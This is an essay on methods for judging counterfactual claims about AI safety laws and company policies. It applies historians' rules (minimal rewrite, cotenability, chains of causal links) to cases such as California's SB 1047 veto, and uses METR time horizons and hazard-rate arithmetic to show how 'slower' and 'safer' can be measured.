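# Drawing defensible conclusions about AI safety institutions from a single history

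## Why one history makes causal claims difficult

AI safety institutions are laws, public bodies, company rules and governance structures meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Most of them date from 2023 or later. Many apply mainly to frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about what these institutions have achieved, and about whether different ones would have made AI development slower or safer. The disagreement is hard to settle because AI has developed only once, under one sequence of firms, laws and rivalries. Historians and social scientists face the same difficulty with wars, revolutions and economic policies, and have developed ways of arguing about it.

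### The missing comparison

To test the claim that stricter rules would have made AI safer, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened under stricter rules. We have records of the rules that governments passed and the harms that followed, but none from a world with stricter rules and otherwise the same people, companies and machines. The claim that stricter rules would have changed nothing has the same problem. A company that credits its safety policy with preventing an accident must likewise assume that the accident would have happened without the policy.

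These claims are counterfactual, which means they describe what would have happened if something in the past had been different. The "if" part (here, stricter rules) is called the antecedent, and the "then" part (safer AI) is called the consequent. Levy (2015) observes in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that nearly all ordinary causal statements contain a counterfactual too, because saying that x caused y implies that y would probably have been different if x had been.

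A law can help cause an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Suppose two laws are in force, and either one alone would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If one law were removed, the other would still block the release, so the outcome does not depend on either law alone. DeMartino (2021), in *The specter of irreparable ignorance*, regards even this as a counterfactual matter, since the analyst has to describe a world in which one cause was absent and another produced the outcome. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, by contrast, argues that counterfactuals help to find causes only in special and rare kinds of systems, and that economists are mistaken to use them as a substitute for causal claims. But counterfactuals are hard to avoid in disputes about AI safety institutions, because people want to know whether things would have gone better under other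 rules.

Let Y₁ be the number of serious AI accidents in a country in a given year with a certain rule in force, and Y₀ the number in the same country and year without it. The effect of the rule is Y₁ − Y₀, but observers can never count both numbers, because the country either adopts the rule or does not. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and *Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method* (Podestà and Madia, 2025) restates it for research on single cases. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives a political example. Yugoslavia revoked Kosovo's autonomy in the late 1980s, so researchers can ask how many of Kosovo's residents died in 1999, but they cannot observe how many would have died had the autonomy continued. Better archives would not remove the problem, because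 even a collection of every email, training log and cabinet minute from the history of AI would record only what happened. Such a collection might still help someone argue about what would have happened otherwise.

### Two ways to supply the missing case

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two strategies for testing causal claims. In the counterfactual strategy, they imagine the case without the supposed cause and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. In the actual-case strategy, they look for other real cases that resemble the original in the respects that matter, some with the cause and some without, and check whether cause and outcome occur together. Fearon's example is the idea that Soviet foreign policy owed more to the country's international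 position than to its domestic politics. A researcher can argue that any Russian government would have made much the same choices, or can compare what other states did in similar and dissimilar positions.

He justifies the need for extra cases with a piece of arithmetic. The degrees of freedom in a study are the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. With one case and one explanatory variable:

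1 − 1 − 1 = −1

On a graph of the amount of harm against the strictness of AI rules, one history gives one point. Any number of straight lines pass through that point, some sloping up and some sloping down, so the data fit "strict rules reduce harm" and "strict rules increase harm" equally well. A second case brings the degrees of freedom to zero, because exactly one line now fits and there is no third point to check it against. Real disputes involve more causes, which makes the problem worse. Someone weighing the strictness of rules against competition between companies, the supply of chips, the flow of investment and the personalities of a few executives has five variables and one case, which gives minus five degrees of freedom. That person would need seven cases to have one degree of freedom.

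Fearon concludes that the researcher must add cases, real or imagined. He resists the idea that researchers can avoid this requirement by using special methods for small numbers of cases, such as process tracing (testing an explanation of one case against evidence about the steps between cause and outcome). As he puts it, statistical principles do not stop operating when the number of cases falls below twenty, or ten.

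His main example, the "cult of the offensive", shows most clearly how the strategies differ in practice. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, proposed that the First World War broke out partly because European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. To test this with actual cases, a researcher would collect many international disputes, measure how strongly the leaders in each believed in striking first, control for other causes, and see whether disputes with stronger beliefs led to war more often. Van Evera used the counterfactual strategy instead. He asked how rational statesmen would have behaved in July 1914 had they recognised the real power of defence. He concluded that they would have mobilised more slowly and had time to correct their mistakes, making a general war very improbable. Scott Sagan responded with a different counterfactual,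 arguing that without offensive plans the great powers could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, and that smaller wars might have become more likely.

In the actual-case strategy, a pattern across cases supports the causal claim. The counterfactual strategy relies instead on historical facts about the situation and on general principles that have some independent credibility, here the principle that leaders act rationally on their beliefs. Fearon notes two difficulties with this. A researcher who wants to show that one cause mattered more than another needs at least two imagined histories, each with one of the causes and without the other. Imagined histories also have no formal measure of error, so the conclusion depends entirely on how plausible the argument is. That is sometimes enough, since, as he remarks, nobody needs a statistical survey to conclude that a gunshot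 through the heart caused a death.

Fearon shows that comparing real countries also rests on a counterfactual. The standard tool for such comparisons is regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes across many cases when each explanatory variable changes. All the causes that the analyst has left out go into an error term, e. To read the estimates as causal, the analyst must assume that the explanatory variables X are unrelated to those omitted causes, written as E(X′e) = 0. According to Fearon, this assumption is credible if and only if it is credible that the omitted causes would not have differed systematically had the cases taken different values on the explanatory variables.

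Suppose a researcher compares thirty countries and finds fewer AI accidents where the rules are stricter. Strict laws may pass more easily in countries with no large AI companies to oppose them, and those countries might have few accidents under any law. If so, a lenient country that had been strict would probably also have lacked large AI companies. Because the regression omits this difference, its estimate of the effect of strict rules includes the effect of having no large AI companies. In a true experiment, a lottery decides which cases receive the treatment, which makes Fearon's proposition true within the limits of chance, but no lottery decides which countries regulate AI. Newer techniques such as synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted average of others, make the choice of comparison more systematic, but the analyst must still assume that the average shows what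 the country itself would have done.

### Whether scholars should ask "what if"

Many historians have thought it improper to ask what would have happened if events had gone differently. E. H. Carr, the British historian of Soviet Russia, called it a parlour game. Levy summarises the complaint that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate freely about what came next, and arrive at the history that suits their politics. Carr also noticed that people mostly ask such questions about recent events. Nobody minds when a historian treats the Norman Conquest as closed, because nobody now wants to reverse it. But people who suffered from the Russian Revolution remembered when other outcomes were possible, and they resented being told why those outcomes did not happen. The history of AI is more recent still. Most of the executives, officials and critics who took part in it are still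 at work, and many have a reputation or a fortune that depends on which alternative seems believable.

The philosopher Michael Oakeshott objected to counterfactual history on principle, calling it "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history" in a passage that Levy quotes. According to a review in *Reviews in History* of his 1933 book *Experience and its Modes*, Oakeshott saw the historical past as a construction made up of "what the evidence obliges us to believe". On this view, surviving evidence from 2023 may oblige a historian to believe that a government signed an order or that a company published a policy, but it cannot oblige anyone to believe in an order that nobody signed.

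The economist DeMartino extends the doubt from history to economics. He accepts that past events are a matter of record, but argues that their causes are unknowable in the way economists commonly take the future to be. Economists who disagree about what a higher minimum wage in New York would do next year also disagree about what past increases did, because in both cases they compare the real city with one that does not exist. He therefore calls causal claims in economics "irreducibly fictitious". He argues that even randomised trials retain some fiction, because researchers need a theory to decide which features of the two groups must match, and another counterfactual to apply the result anywhere else.

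DeMartino's most damaging point is that researchers need the right causal theory to choose the right imagined history, or counterfactual, but need the right counterfactual to establish that theory. Starting from the same facts about AI, an analyst who believes that competition makes companies cut corners on testing will imagine a safer world under strict rules, while one who believes that strict rules drive the work to less careful companies will imagine a more dangerous one. Engineers have dependable counterfactuals because they can often isolate the system they study, but DeMartino thinks social scientists generally cannot identify the single correct one. He does not conclude that all counterfactuals are equally bad or that scholars should give them up. He would judge the available ones by how well they prepare people for futures they cannot predict.

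At the start of the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of counterfactual reasoning. Levy quotes his conclusion: "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones". Weber took his examples from the historian Eduard Meyer, who had dismissed questions about what might have been as unanswerable but then answered several himself. Two shots set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, and Meyer considered it irrelevant who had fired them, because any accident would have started the conflict. He gave far more weight to Bismarck's decision for war in 1866. Weber pointed out that both judgements are counterfactual, since they imply that the uprising would have happened without the shots but that 1866 would have gone differently without Bismarck's decision. A historian who refuses to make such judgements cannot tell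 an important cause from a trivial one, and can only write a chronicle. People who say that another company would soon have launched a popular chatbot if OpenAI had not are treating the launch of ChatGPT as Meyer treated the Berlin shots.

Weber also described how to make the judgement. The historian imagines one component of the situation changed, then draws on documented facts about the rest of the situation and general rules about how people tend to act in such situations. The answer is a matter of degree. Weber thought a Persian victory at Marathon in 490 BC would have favoured the development of a different Greek culture, without making it certain.

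This partly answers Oakeshott, because half of the material is ordinary historical evidence. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, adds that ordinary history is less certain than its defenders suppose. Historians seldom have proof of anyone's motives, so they infer them from character, past behaviour and circumstances. They would use the same method to work out what a different leader would have done. Historians can even investigate some counterfactuals through documents. German documents, for example, help them investigate whether a firmer Britain and France could have deterred Hitler. Lebow also notes that Carr himself maintained that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him.

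Weber showed that historians need counterfactuals, but not that they can get them right. DeMartino's rival theorists dispute the general rules of behaviour that Weber relies on, and Weber admitted that his degrees of possibility are not numerical. Levy favours the method but accepts that no direct empirical test of a counterfactual is possible. Fearon gives no firm verdict on the method and asks only that researchers make their counterfactuals explicit and defensible. The answer can also depend on how a researcher frames the question. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome had become impossible. The two answers should logically agree, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when they considered the violent alternatives. The reliability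 of a counterfactual about AI will depend mostly on the rule of behaviour behind it, and rules about how companies would respond to laws that nobody passed are much weaker than what doctors know about gunshots.

### The history at issue, 2010 to December 2026

In December 2026 the leading frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with several Chinese companies close behind. The table gives the dates of some main events, but their order does not show what caused what.

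| Year | Developers | Company commitments | Laws and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founders start DeepMind in London | | |
| 2012 | A University of Toronto neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest | | |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | | |
| 2015 | Founders launch OpenAI as a non-profit | | |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | | |
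| 2018 | | OpenAI publishes its charter | |
| 2019 | OpenAI adds a profit-making arm; Microsoft invests in it | | |
| 2020 | OpenAI announces the language model GPT-3 | | |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) | | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China (October) |
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 (March); Google merges its main AI laboratories as Google DeepMind (April) | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House (July); Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (September) and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework (December) | China's interim rules on generative AI take effect (August); President Biden signs an executive order on AI (October); Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes (November) |
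| 2024 | | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework (May); sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit (May) | The EU's AI Act enters into force (August); California's governor vetoes the frontier-model bill SB 1047 (September) |
| 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model (January); OpenAI turns its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation (October) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (July) | President Trump revokes the Biden order (January); EU duties for providers of general-purpose models begin (August); California enacts the transparency law SB 53 (September) |
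| 2026 | | Anthropic issues a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February) | SB 53 takes effect (January); the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins (August) |

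## Stating the claim and choosing an alternative that could have happened

People usually argue about the history of AI in slogans, such as "regulation would have made AI safer". Nobody can test that claim, because it does not specify which regulation, in which country, from what date, or which harms count. Two people can disagree about it for years while imagining different histories. In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published the first systematic rules for counterfactual arguments, which Levy later revised. Under these rules the analyst should specify exactly what would have been different and what would have followed (clarity), change as little of the real past as possible (the minimal rewrite), and avoid assumptions that contradict one another (cotenability).

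### From a slogan to a claim

Stating a counterfactual claim clearly is harder than it looks. Many people have claimed that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Levy points out that he could have survived in several ways. The assassin, Gavrilo Princip, might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife Sophie, or never fired, or there might have been no plot. Austria-Hungary's response, and therefore the chance of war, would have depended on which of these happened. "No war" is just as vague, since it could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and the period could be that summer or the next several years.

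A claim about AI needs the same detail, and it must also say what the actual outcome is being contrasted with. The philosopher Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that historical explanations answer questions of the form "Why X rather than Y?" by naming a factor that was present and the alternative to it that would have produced Y. Virmajoki warns against supposing that an event did not occur without specifying what happened instead. For example, the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who in 1919 confirmed Einstein's prediction that gravity bends starlight, was a Quaker who hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. "If Eddington had not been a Quaker" might mean that he held other religious beliefs, or that he had lost his faith in humanity, and the two lead to very different histories.

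The contrast between an event and its alternative is especially easy to get wrong when the event may have prevented another one. Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, recommends stating the contrast explicitly in such cases, because people tend to mistake the event that never happened for the proper alternative. Take the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. A critic might believe that they made AI less safe by relieving the pressure on Congress to pass a binding law. This critic is comparing the commitments with the law, but the alternative to making the commitments was not making them. The claim that Congress would then have passed a law is separate, and the critic needs to support it with evidence instead of assuming it in the contrast.

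With these parts in place, the slogan about regulation could become this claim. If California's governor had signed the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in September 2024 rather than vetoing it, AI systems would have caused fewer accidents costing more than $10 million in the United States between January 2025 and December 2026. The antecedent is the signature, and the contrast is the veto. The consequent has a two-year period and a measure, the number of accidents above a certain cost. The measure needs to be chosen carefully because a count of the incidents that companies report, for example, could rise under a law that required more reporting, even if AI had become safer.

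Detail improves a claim, but every extra condition makes the imagined history less probable, so Levy recommends moderate specificity. Suppose the governor had an even chance of signing the bill, the state then had an even chance of paying for proper enforcement, and the courts had an even chance of upholding the law. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. An argument that depends on all three therefore concerns a much less likely world than one that depends only on the signature.

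### Possible, probable, or different by a stated amount

Someone who says stricter rules "would have" prevented an accident may mean that the rules could have prevented it, probably would have, or would have lowered the risk by a certain amount. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

To show that an outcome was possible, an analyst needs only one consistent path to it from the antecedent. Claims of possibility are easy to defend but give little guidance on policy, because many things were possible. To show that the outcome was probable, the analyst must also explain why that path was likelier than the others. For example, the political scientist Frank Harvey tested the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had won the 2000 presidential election. As Levy recounts, Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion,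 the failures of American intelligence and Gore's likely dealings with Saddam Hussein. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war as well, though peace could still have been possible.

A claim about an amount requires a measure and a way to estimate its value in a world that nobody observed, usually a mathematical model or a set of comparison cases. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a major accident from 10% to 5%. An accident is unlikely in any given year with or without the rule, so the rule's supporters need to establish the five-percentage-point difference.

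In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (2022), Jeong argues that historians who ask "what if" identify what made a difference, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a cause. When several antecedents seem to play a similar role, Jeong proposes a sequence of counterfactual tests. If two laws would each block the same dangerous release, an analyst could imagine removing each in turn and then both. The release would go ahead only without both laws, so they make a difference together but not individually.

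### Measuring "slower"

Many people who wish that AI had developed more slowly also think that it would then have been safer. Slower and safer are different consequents, and they need different measures. The clearest measure of slowness is delay. The analyst picks a capability, finds when AI reached it, and estimates when AI would have reached that same capability in the alternative history. If someone claims only that AI in 2026 would have been "less advanced", readers can't tell whether they mean by a month or by a decade.

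*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the Berkeley research non-profit METR, provides one suitable scale by tracking how difficult a task each new model can manage. METR's researchers assembled a large set of software tasks and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, recording how long the successful attempts took. They then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 could work unattended, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

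From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). By 2026 the pace had quickened to one doubling about every 3.6 months. A doubling time makes it possible to convert a delay into a difference in capability at a given date:

factor in task length = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If AI had been a year behind in late 2026, the best models would have had about a tenth of their actual time horizon, given a doubling time of 3.6 months (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, a year's delay would have reduced the time horizon by a factor of only 3.3.

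This conversion assumes that progress in the alternative history runs at the real speed but starts late, as it might after a one-year ban on training larger models. If a rule instead slowed progress continuously, the delay would be longer for more advanced capabilities. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour in both histories, then doubles every 3.6 months in the real one and every 7.2 months in the other. The alternative history would reach a two-hour horizon 3.6 months late and a 32-hour horizon, five doublings from the start, 18 months late. Anyone who claims a delay should therefore name the capability as well as the number of months.

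Time horizons are an imperfect scale. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a factor of ten does not represent the same loss of ability everywhere on the scale.

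The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters less for estimates of delay, because it would shift the scale in the same way in both histories.

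A bigger problem is that other measures produce very different results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about 18 months to grow by a factor of 33, so two analysts who disagreed only about which measure to use could date the same capability that far apart.

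The published horizons also do not cover every model. METR publishes results for public models and warns readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable ones. If a law had postponed releases by a year while companies kept training in private, the chart would show a one-year delay even though the companies would have had the capability on the original date.

### Measuring "safer"

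Slower development may be safer, but it is not safer by definition. The usual measure of danger over time is the hazard rate, the probability of a specified harm per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard rate stays at h per year for n years, the chance that the harm occurs at some point is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI carries a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe for five years, until reliable safeguards end the risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Now suppose that a slowdown halves the yearly risk but also delays the safeguards, so the risk lasts 12 years. The total is then 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. The slower history is more dangerous overall, even though each of its first five years is safer. The two totals would be equal if the slower period lasted about ten years.

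The period a claim covers can reverse its conclusion. Over the first five years, the risk is 4.9% in the slower history and 9.6% in the faster one, so an analyst who counts only those years will call the slower history safer. Much also depends on how people use the extra time. The total risk over 12 years would be 5.8% if researchers used that time to lower the yearly risk to 0.5%, but 21.5% if the yearly risk stayed at 2%. People who say that slower is safer are in effect assuming that the yearly risk falls by a larger proportion than the dangerous period grows.

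### Which changes could have happened

Once the claim is clear, the analyst has to choose an antecedent. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, it should be a change that people can easily imagine having happened. A few different ballots in Florida would have made Gore president. The plot against Franz Ferdinand could easily have failed, and Levy thinks that, beforehand, failure was more likely than success. He adds, as a corollary, that a rewrite is better the more probable the alternative was at the time and the less probable the real event was. The rule restricts only the antecedent. Its consequences may be enormous or, as in Harvey's account of Gore and Iraq, nonexistent.

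The rule has the same purpose as changing only one thing in an experiment. If several things change at once, nobody can tell which of them altered the outcome. A change to history can never be perfectly isolated, because societies are so interconnected. As the ecologist Garrett Hardin put it, "we can never do merely one thing." Close elections, failed assassinations and sudden deaths come nearest, because a different outcome would have changed who led and left most of the economy, the political system and public attitudes as they were.

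Scholars disagree about how to tell whether a decision could have gone the other way. The historian Niall Ferguson would accept only alternatives that people considered at the time. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen are stricter and accept only policies that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated" (quoted in Levy). Their test works well for laws, because votes and vetoes leave a record of how close a proposal came to passing. But the test can exclude too much. The historian Paul Schroeder wanted scholars to also examine options that leaders failed to see. Virmajoki gives an example from science, where few people in the late nineteenth century thought a fundamental change in physics was plausible, and one soon happened.

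Levy deals with overlooked options by asking why leaders overlooked them. If an official's report failed to arrive in a system that normally ran smoothly, a history in which it arrived is a minimal rewrite. If leaders ignored an option because they thought it too expensive or feared the reaction at home, then to consider it they would have had to be different people or face different pressures. For example, if a government never discussed licensing AI companies because its ministers expected to lose the next election over it, a history in which it did is not a minimal rewrite.

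Game theory can make this distinction more exact. Suppose two companies each choose between releasing a model early and testing it for longer. If each does better by releasing early whatever the other does, a history in which both wait fails Levy's test because it requires them to act against their own interests. If each prefers to wait when the other waits, and to release early when the other does, then both outcomes are equilibria, which means that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. A history in which both waited is then a fair alternative. An analyst has to decide which of these situations the companies were in before imagining an AI industry that tested its models for longer.

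Changes to a country's political or economic system rarely qualify, because such systems develop gradually and a different one would have required many other changes. Levy's example is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been democratic. The events needed to create a democratic Soviet Union by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. Scholars call this a miracle counterfactual, because it doesn't explain how the imagined world could have arisen from the real one. It can't show what caused a particular event, but Levy accepts that scholars can still use it to explore the logic of a theory, such as the theory that rivalry between two great powers is unstable whatever their governments.

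### Fogel's railways

Even with a clear antecedent, the analyst has to decide what else changes and what stays the same. A Gore presidency would have brought different advisers and a different relationship with Congress, and any argument about Iraq depends on assumptions about both. Cotenability, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is the requirement that such assumptions fit the antecedent and each other.

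The best-known failure comes from *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), in which Robert Fogel asked how the American economy would have developed without railways. He built a mathematical model from economic theory and data of the time, and concluded that little would have been different. He argued in part that Americans would have replaced railways by extending their canals and developing the internal combustion engine and the car. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that an economy with the technology to build cars would also have had the technology to build railways. Fogel's substitute therefore depended on technology that undermined his antecedent, an America without railways.

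Levy mentions that laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked the railways without blocking the alternatives. This removes the contradiction by changing the claim to one about an America that could have built railways but did not allow them. The analyst must then explain why the politicians or financiers who stopped the railways would have left canals and cars alone.

The historian Richard Evans, whom Virmajoki discusses, reads Fogel as measuring what railways contributed to the economy, which did not require imagining a history in which nobody built them. Fogel would then not have to explain their absence, but the difficulty about substitutes would remain, because the estimated contribution still depends on what carries the goods instead. Railways will look more valuable if the model includes only canals than if it also includes lorries.

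Arguments about AI often change one event while holding fixed others that may have depended on it. Some people claim that if the United States had banned the training of frontier models in 2023, Chinese companies would have built equally capable ones by the same dates. But the ban would have removed the American frontier models of the following years, and it may also have removed much of what Chinese developers learned from those models, from the research behind them and from the customers and investors they attracted. An analyst who keeps the Chinese timetable unchanged has to explain how those companies would have kept to it. Supporters of a ban can err in the other direction by assuming that other governments would have copied the American law while international rivalry otherwise stayed the same.

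### Too much or too little

Schroeder thought that the search for plausible antecedents leads to a dilemma, because a major change alters too much for anyone to trace the consequences, while a minor change alters too little to explain why history went as it did. This is a serious objection for anyone interested in AI safety institutions, since the antecedents that pass the tests most easily are single decisions, but most people want to know about whole regulatory regimes or economic systems.

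Levy replies that small events can have very large effects, as the assassination of 1914 and the American election of 2000 suggest. He also cites research on critical junctures, relatively short periods when people's choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects. A choice made in such a period can later reinforce itself. If a state passes an AI law and companies build their testing procedures around it, those companies may want other states to copy it rather than write different laws, and each copy makes the original harder to repeal. A close decision could then shape regulation for decades. But the analyst has to produce evidence of the reinforcement, since many close decisions turn out to make little difference. Finding that a decision made little difference is also useful, because it counts in favour of deeper causes.

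Virmajoki goes further and rejects the demand for plausibility. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he would have the analyst stipulate an intervention, a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor. A storm is likely when a barometer's reading falls because air pressure has dropped, but not when someone pushes the needle down with a finger. Only the push is an intervention on the reading, and it shows that the reading does not cause storms, even though falling pressure is the more likely reason for a low reading.

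Virmajoki also argues that looking for a plausible way an alternative could have come about can change the question. Suppose an analyst wants to know what a strict American licensing law in 2023 would have done, and decides that Congress would have passed one only after a terrible AI accident in 2022. The accident would itself have frightened companies and customers, so the analyst would be estimating the combined effects of the accident and the law. An analyst interested only in the law would do better to assume it passed, without explaining how.

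This is a good reason not to dismiss an antecedent merely for being unlikely. It helps less with very large changes, because the analyst must still be able to change one thing without directly changing the rest. Eddington's case easily meets this requirement, because his observation would have failed if clouds had covered the stars. Nobody has described a comparable intervention that replaces an economic system but leaves its companies, technologies and governments in place for comparison. Virmajoki accepts that some antecedents make no sense because no intervention could bring them about. For changes as large as replacing an economic system, his approach raises much the same doubts as the minimal-rewrite rule.

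### Four alternatives for AI

The table ranks four antecedents from the most to the least defensible.

| Antecedent | How close it came | What else would have had to change |
|---|---|---|
| California's governor signs SB 1047 in September 2024 | The legislature had passed the bill, and one person's veto stopped it | Almost nothing before the signature |
| President Biden's executive order on AI stays in force after January 2025 | The order was already in force, but Donald Trump had campaigned on revoking it | The result of the 2024 election, and with it many officials and policies |
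| Congress requires a licence to train frontier models from 2023 | Politicians and executives discussed licensing, but no such law came close to passing | The views of many legislators, or some shock that changed them |
| The world economy has no competing private companies | No government considered it as a policy for AI | The origins of nearly every developer, and of the chip and internet industries |

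The reversed veto passes Capoccia and Kelemen's test, but Schroeder's objection applies most strongly to it. It concerns one bill in one state, so an estimate of its effects would not show what a strict national regime would have done. Keeping the Biden order is a weaker rewrite than it first appears. The order already existed, but the 2024 election margin was wider than Florida's in 2000, and a different president would also have made different decisions about chip exports, energy and relations with China. Any of these could have affected the speed or safety of AI.

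Federal licensing did not come close to becoming law. An analyst can still assume it had passed, as Virmajoki suggests, as long as the conclusion is about what the law would have done and not whether politicians missed a real chance to pass it.

The fourth antecedent changes history so early that the same companies, and perhaps the same technologies, would not exist to be compared. People who want to know how private competition affected AI can learn more from smaller changes, such as a decision by OpenAI's leaders in 2019 not to add a profit-making arm. That change would leave every other company and its investors competing as before, so even a convincing answer about OpenAI would not show the full effect of private competition.

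## Working out what would have followed

The antecedent of a counterfactual specifies only the change that starts the alternative history. The analyst still has to argue from that change to the outcome, and each step is a claim about what people would have done in a situation they never faced. These arguments often seem stronger than they are, because a series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely.

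### Counting the links

Suppose a supporter of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, says it would have prevented a particular accident in 2026. The full argument has five steps: the courts would have upheld the law, the company responsible would have tested its model more thoroughly than it did, the tests would have revealed the fault behind the accident, managers would have delayed the release to fix the fault, and the fix would have worked.

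If each link has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of the whole chain is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

That is about one in three. For the whole chain to reach 80%, each link would need a probability of nearly 96%.

It is easy to forget that each link's probability should be estimated given that the earlier links held. A company that tests thoroughly because it takes the law seriously is also more likely than most to act on what it finds. The fourth link's probability is therefore the chance of a delay at a company that has already done the tests and found the fault. Using the figure for companies in general would make the chain look weaker than it is.

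The result also leaves out other ways the law could have prevented the accident. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported dangers, so a worker might have exposed the fault even if the tests had missed it. If routes like that add ten percentage points, the probability that the law would have prevented the accident is 43%.

Each figure needs support. Levy argues that this kind of reasoning has to rely on theory more than ordinary history does, because nobody can observe the steps. Different theories can support different links, as long as each is well established in its own field and they do not contradict one another. For example, constitutional precedents can help show whether the courts would have upheld the law, and studies of airlines or drug companies can help show how firms respond to safety rules. Levy also wants every general rule to have consequences that someone can check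 in real cases. The claim that a company would have ignored the law because of its culture needs evidence of that culture in something the company actually did.

### Why claims should stay close to the change

Every extra year adds causal links and gives unrelated events more chances to interfere. Fearon illustrated the problem with cellular automata in a chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all change at once, in steps, according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row and each is either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbors.

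Anyone who knows the rule can predict a cell's next state from three cells. Predicting its state ten steps ahead can require knowing 21 cells, and a hundred steps ahead 201, because influence can spread by one cell in each direction at every step. Under some rules, a mistake about a single cell can reverse the answer. The distant future is very hard to predict even though nothing in the system is random.

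Societies have many more rules than this, and less reliable ones. Fearon therefore proposed judging a counterfactual plausible only if the mechanisms it relies on are well understood and it covers too little time and space for them to interact chaotically. Levy would allow longer causal chains if the analyst admits how much less certain they are. The historian Bob Richards raised a similar objection to *Darwin Deleted*, a book that imagines science without Charles Darwin. *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* quotes his view that removing so powerful a cause "must shatter all expectations" about what came next.

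This objection weakens some long-range claims more than others. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* explains that in a chaotic system, the flap of a butterfly's wings can determine whether a particular tornado occurs without changing the probability of a tornado. Similarly, nobody could say which company would have led AI in 2026 if one founder had chosen another career. But an analyst might still say something about how much computing power the leading company would have used, because chip prices and investment affect that whoever is in charge. Levy makes the related point that the stock market's overall value is easier to predict over the long term than the short term.

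### Events that bring history back

In 1965 Vietcong forces attacked an American base at Pleiku, and many people regard this as an important cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who disagreed: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Without that attack there would probably have been another, or American officials who wanted to escalate could have provoked one. Levy calls such replacements redirecting events, because they return the alternative history to the actual course of events.

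Because of redirecting events, a change that seems to prevent an outcome would often only delay it. If a new pretext for escalation had a 30% chance of arising in any given year, the chance of at least one within five years would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Without Pleiku, the escalation would then probably still have happened, after an average wait of a little over three years.

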